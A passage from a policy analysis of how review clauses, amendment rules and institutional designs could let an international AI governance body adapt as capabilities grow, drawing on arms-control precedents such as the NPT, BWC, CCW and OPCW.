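Voting on procedure looks like the safer reform. It might have allowed both the 2026 CCW review and the BWC's annual meetings to move past Russia's objections to observers. NPT rules already permit an immediate vote on procedural questions, so the obstacle there is reluctance to use them.

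It would not have changed the main result of the CCW conference, because the word "negotiate" was a matter of substance. Under Rosert's rule, the members that wanted a protocol might well have had the votes, given that 163 states had called for negotiations in the General Assembly a few weeks earlier. They would probably have produced something like the Arms Trade Treaty, which is in force for its members but does not include the United States or Russia. Whether that is better than a weak mandate with both countries taking part depends on whether a rule is useful before the strongest states accept it. A rule on arms exports has some use, since each exporter can apply it to its own sales. A limit on weapons that armies fear facing in war is harder for a state to keep alone, as the withdrawals from the landmine ban show.

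## Whether scheduled reviews would let an AI body grow

Governments have written review clauses into their first agreements on AI, but none provides for inspectors or a body like the OPCW. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an October survey, counts only one international AI instrument that binds the states that ratify it. The rest are voluntary, such as the G7's code of conduct for companies that develop advanced models.

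A review clause can commit a treaty's parties to very little. In ordinary usage, reviewing a treaty means reconsidering it and revising it means changing it, but the legal line between the two is unclear, according to an article published by the IAEA. A review clause is therefore informative only if it also specifies who decides, by what rule, and what they can change.

### Clauses that governments have adopted

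The binding instrument is a convention on AI, human rights and democracy by the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the European Union. It takes effect once five signatories, including three of the Council's own members, have ratified it. Under Article 23 the parties "shall consult periodically", including on whether to supplement or amend the convention, but the convention sets no dates for these consultations. A Conference of the Parties meets when necessary, and must meet if the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council's member governments, or a majority of the parties asks for it.

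The conference can recommend how to interpret the convention, but changing the text is much harder because the Committee of Ministers has to approve an amendment and then every party has to accept it. This is stricter than the BWC, whose amendments need only a majority and bind only the parties that accept them. The convention also does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so the conference could do little about an unreleased model under the present text. The preamble offers an easier way to add rules by describing the convention as a framework that "may be supplemented by further instruments".

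The United Nations has set a more definite date for a review. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to report on AI every year and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and others. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides that the continuation of the panel's and the Dialogue's terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon by the General Assembly" when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13* schedules that review for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Before then, the two co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

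No single state can block this review, because the Assembly can decide by vote. It adopted the 2025 resolution without a vote, but it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A similar majority could give the panel more tasks.

But the Assembly can't order a government or a company to hand over information. In its resolution, it limited both bodies to non-military AI and told the panel to avoid prescribing policy. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that the Dialogue will produce nothing binding. AI will also have to share time at the review with other subjects. According to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*, governments have already asked for the review to consider how well the Compact fits with the UN's older work on the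 information society.

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit provision for a review that could let an AI body grow. Before lawmakers amended the act in July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 112* required the Commission to report by August 2028 on "whether the AI Office has been given sufficient powers and competences". The AI Office is the Commission unit that supervises the most capable models. A wider report, due by August 2029, was to consider whether the EU needs a new agency. The Commission was also to check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses needed changing. It can update some parts of the act on its own, including the list of high-risk uses, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. Larger changes need approval from the European Parliament and the member governments, but neither has to be unanimous.

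This is domestic law that courts enforce, so it is only a partial guide to what a treaty could do. Lawmakers who can act at any time can weaken rules as easily as strengthen them, and here they did not wait for the 2028 reports. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act on 8 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

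### Draft treaties on superintelligence

Researchers have drafted agreements that go far beyond a modest body. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American group expects superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. The agreement would ban large training runs and put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, which could later admit others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist.

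The draft borrows the NPT's review clause but shortens the interval to three years, and the commentary suggests that even this may be too long. All members would attend "to assess the operation of this Agreement", but the clause gives the conference nothing to decide. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Executive Council agreed on them, without anyone else ratifying them. A member that disliked an amendment could leave, but only with 12 months' notice and after giving up its large clusters of AI chips. Such a regime could grow within days if the United States and China both wanted it to, but either could block it.

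Scher and colleagues cite the NPT and BWC reviews as evidence that members can strengthen a treaty without amending it. The BWC's record gives them some support, but NPT members added something at only four of their 11 reviews.

The same institute's leaders have also published a version with very different rules. *Article III*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. All members would meet at least once a year, with one vote each. A council of 15, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would seek consensus and, if it failed within 24 hours, take most decisions by simple majority, with no vetoes. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could in principle tighten the limits on AI training over the objections of both the United States and China, which makes it hard to imagine either country signing.

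Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks instead how such limits should be relaxed. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for safely resuming AI development. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke found that none of the eight earlier arms control and environmental regimes he examined had specified conditions for ending its restrictions.

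| Text | When members review it | Who can change it | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | When a majority of parties or the Committee of Ministers asks | The Committee of Ministers, then the parties | Every party must accept |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Session opening in September 2027 | The General Assembly | Majority vote, or two-thirds on important questions |
| EU AI Act, before the July 2026 changes | Every year for two lists; 2028, 2029 and 2031 for wider questions | The European Parliament and member governments | Majorities in both |
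| Scher and colleagues' draft | Every three years | The United States and China | Consensus |
| If Anyone Builds It draft | At least once a year | A council of 15, for technical limits | Simple majority |
| Finke's proposal | After five years | The parties | They agree, or it ends |

Under all three of the researchers' proposals, members would meet to reconsider the rules within five years.

### A body founded in 2027

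Suppose that 60 governments, including the United States and China, create an AI body in January 2027 and schedule its first review for January 2032. The body has a small secretariat and a narrow mandate: members report serious AI accidents and any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power.

AI systems could change a lot in those five years. One common measure of their progress is the length of task the best systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The UK AI Security Institute found 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter version of METR's measure, and the AI company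 Anthropic gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15 | About 33,000-fold |
| 7 months | 8.6 | About 380-fold |

This is arithmetic on measured trends, not a forecast. Starting from a 16-hour task, the slower rate leads to tasks that would take one person about three working years. The faster rate leads to about 260 working years, which is hardly meaningful as a single task. METR has warned that its current tests are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so nobody can yet check whether the trend is continuing. A system that can do tasks twice as long also isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

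Still, even the slower rate would probably make the founding text outdated before its first review. The threshold for reporting training runs is the obvious weak point. Scher and colleagues note that developers keep finding better methods and data, so the same amount of computing produces more capable models over time. A threshold that covered all the most powerful systems in 2027 could miss many of the most powerful ones two or three years later.

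Suppose that by June 2029 the members can see this happening. Task length has by then grown about 20-fold at the slower rate or 180-fold at the faster one. Most members want to lower the threshold and give the secretariat a new power to test models before companies release them.

### Five designs for the same problem

How soon the members could act depends on the founding text. The dates below are the earliest plausible and assume that enough states agree.

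| Design | Precedent | Lower threshold | Power to test models | State most able to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-yearly review by consensus | NPT, BWC | January 2032 | January 2032 | Any member |
| Annual conference with a two-thirds vote | OPCW | Late 2029 | Late 2029, with first results around 2031 | None alone, but the United States could refuse access |
| Framework with optional protocols | CCW | Around 2034 | Around 2034 | The United States, by staying out |
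| Five-year term that members must renew | NPT before 1995 | January 2032 | January 2032, as a price for renewal | Probably the United States, by letting the body lapse |
| Technical body that updates standards | OPCW's chemical lists | July 2029 | Not available | The United States or China, if each has a veto |

The United States and China matter most because their companies build the leading models. Their likely objections are inferred from what they have done under other treaties.

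If reviews took place every five years and required consensus, one objection in 2032 would delay both changes until 2037. The objection might have nothing to do with AI. Russia has held up other meetings over observers and over Ukraine, and a state with few leading AI companies would lose little by doing the same here. Washington and Beijing would probably like this design because each would keep a veto, and they would probably save their objections for the review. The United States might argue, as it did against the BWC protocol in 2001, that outside testing would expose commercial secrets without catching a determined cheat. China and the United States both rejected compulsory IAEA reviews of their reactors as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and either could say the same about tests of its companies' models.

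With an annual conference and a two-thirds vote, members could act within months. But in the 12 months between meetings, task length would grow about threefold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one. New powers also take time to use. The OPCW's attribution team published its first report 21 months after the vote that created it. Over 21 months, task length would grow about eightfold at the slower rate and 40-fold at the faster one.

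The larger difficulty is getting access to AI models. OPCW majorities mostly gave instructions to the organization's own staff, not to member governments, whereas a vote to test American models would achieve little if the US government told its companies not to cooperate. The US would presumably object that dozens of countries without major AI companies could outvote the countries that have them. China, which was in the minority when OPCW members created the attribution team, might expect a Western-led majority to use an AI body against it.

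If the CCW is a guide, optional protocols are the slowest way to respond. Its protocol on explosive remnants took about two years to go from the first expert talks to an agreed text, and its laser protocol took effect almost three years after the text was agreed. The founders of an AI body could speed up the process by requiring five ratifications instead of the CCW's 20 and by letting willing states adopt a protocol without everyone's consent.

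A protocol without the United States would not cover many of the most advanced models, but its members could still refuse to let untested models onto their markets, which would give foreign companies a commercial reason to accept testing. For that reason, the United States might resist a protocol it had no intention of joining, as it resisted a binding mandate on autonomous weapons in November 2026. China might object to its rivals writing rules that its companies would have to follow abroad.

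How much bargaining power a fixed term gives members depends on how much the major powers want to keep the body. States with doubts about the NPT won promises in 1995 because the nuclear powers badly wanted to make the treaty permanent. A modest AI body that collects reports would give its members little to bargain with, as is true of the BWC's support unit, because neither Washington nor Beijing would lose much if the AI body closed.

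A fixed term would have more force if the body also enforced limits on AI training. But then the state that expected to gain most from the end of the limits could wait for the term to expire. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which suggests that this state would be the United States, although China might be just as keen for the limits to end if it were close to overtaking. Finke also warns that companies expecting the limits to lapse would spend the last years preparing to expand, and that the renewal date would attract lobbying. The New START nuclear treaty expired without a replacement after its ten-year term and a five-year extension.

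It matters whether an agreement continues or ends by default. One proposal in 1995 would have renewed the NPT automatically unless a majority voted to stop it. That default protects the regime but weakens the bargaining power that makes a fixed term attractive. Finke's agreement has the riskier default, since it ends unless the parties agree on something. He would also let a member leave on four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre so far. The United States might welcome an exit date but refuse to make concessions for a renewal. China might suspect that the limits would expire just when American companies were ready to move ahead.

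A technical body is by far the fastest way to change the threshold. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, its director could change the limits at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Task length would grow by about a fifth in that time at the faster rate. Either country could block the change from continuing, whereas under the OPCW's procedure for chemical lists, an objection only sends a change to a vote. In civil aviation, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, but a state that can't meet one only has to notify the others of the difference.

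Environmental treaties offer another model. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of how these treaties change, reports that many scholars argue they need to adapt easily because scientific knowledge advances quickly. The same reasoning applies to a figure for computing power in an AI treaty.

It does not apply to a new power over companies, which members would hardly leave to technical staff. The test-ban treaty makes a similar distinction. According to an analysis of its amendment article posted by the Federation of American Scientists, even a review conference can't take up an amendment. Amendments require a separate Amendment Conference, while administrative and technical changes follow their own procedure. The United States would probably object to foreign officials setting binding rules for American companies without Congress, though it might accept non-binding standards, which it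 preferred for autonomous weapons. China would probably insist on a veto or a say in choosing the experts.

These designs can be combined, and the OPCW already has several of them. But combining them doesn't remove the central problem in the example, which is that members can change a number quickly but have only slow or uncertain ways to gain access to a company's unreleased model.

### The case for a weak review

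Supporters of starting small can argue that even a review with little power keeps a subject on the agenda. Governments have to send a delegate with instructions, so ministries have to form a view. The UN's review in 2027 will require them to form one on the scientific panel. BWC members kept meeting without verification talks and eventually put verification back on their agenda. NPT members kept complaining about the rules for nuclear exports until they agreed on a stricter standard.

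An existing body can also act sooner after a disaster. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety agreed on new reporting guidance within 18 months of the Fukushima accident, because they already had a treaty, a meeting schedule and a document to revise. No such convention existed at the time of Chernobyl. Governments agreed within months on two narrower treaties, on notifying other countries of an accident and on helping them respond, but they took eight years to adopt a convention with rules on preventing accidents.

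This is a good argument for having some body in place before governments urgently need it, but a weaker one for relying on reviews to strengthen that body. The changes in the BWC and NPT examples each took about 20 years. Governments can also use a weak body as an excuse, answering calls for stricter rules by pointing to the next meeting.

### What is different about AI

In most of the treaties with review conferences, governments own or closely supervise what the treaty covers, so a defence ministry, for example, knows how many warheads it has. With AI, private companies hold most of the important information, including how they trained a model, what their safety tests found and what went wrong inside the company. A government can report to an international body only what its companies have told it. The G7 has tried to address this by asking companies directly. Since February 2025, they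 have been able to publish voluntary reports on how they follow its code of conduct.

Like AI companies, chemical companies are privately owned, and the OPCW can inspect their plants because its treaty requires each member to pass laws that bind companies on its territory. The OPCW had this authority from the day the treaty took effect and did not need a review to get it. Many members were slow to pass the laws, so an AI body that gained access to companies only in 2032 might wait much longer before it could use that access everywhere.

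The concentration of the AI industry could make an AI body's work easier, because a few national laws could cover most of the relevant information. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, and that training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. But only a few governments could pass those laws, and the body's other members would depend on those governments.

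The other difference is how fast AI changes. NPT members start preparing for a review about three years in advance. In that time, task length would grow about 35-fold at the slower rate and 500-fold at the faster one, so delegates could spend much of a conference negotiating over risks from systems that companies had already replaced. Blinding lasers were easier to address under the conventional weapons treaty because they did not change much while members were discussing them.

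An AI body's right to question companies, its protection of trade secrets and its division of costs would matter as much in 2032 as in 2027. Members could sensibly discuss these at a review every five years and leave thresholds and test methods, which would go out of date sooner, to a technical body. But the right to question companies is what the United States and China have most reason to refuse, and either could block it in a review that required consensus.
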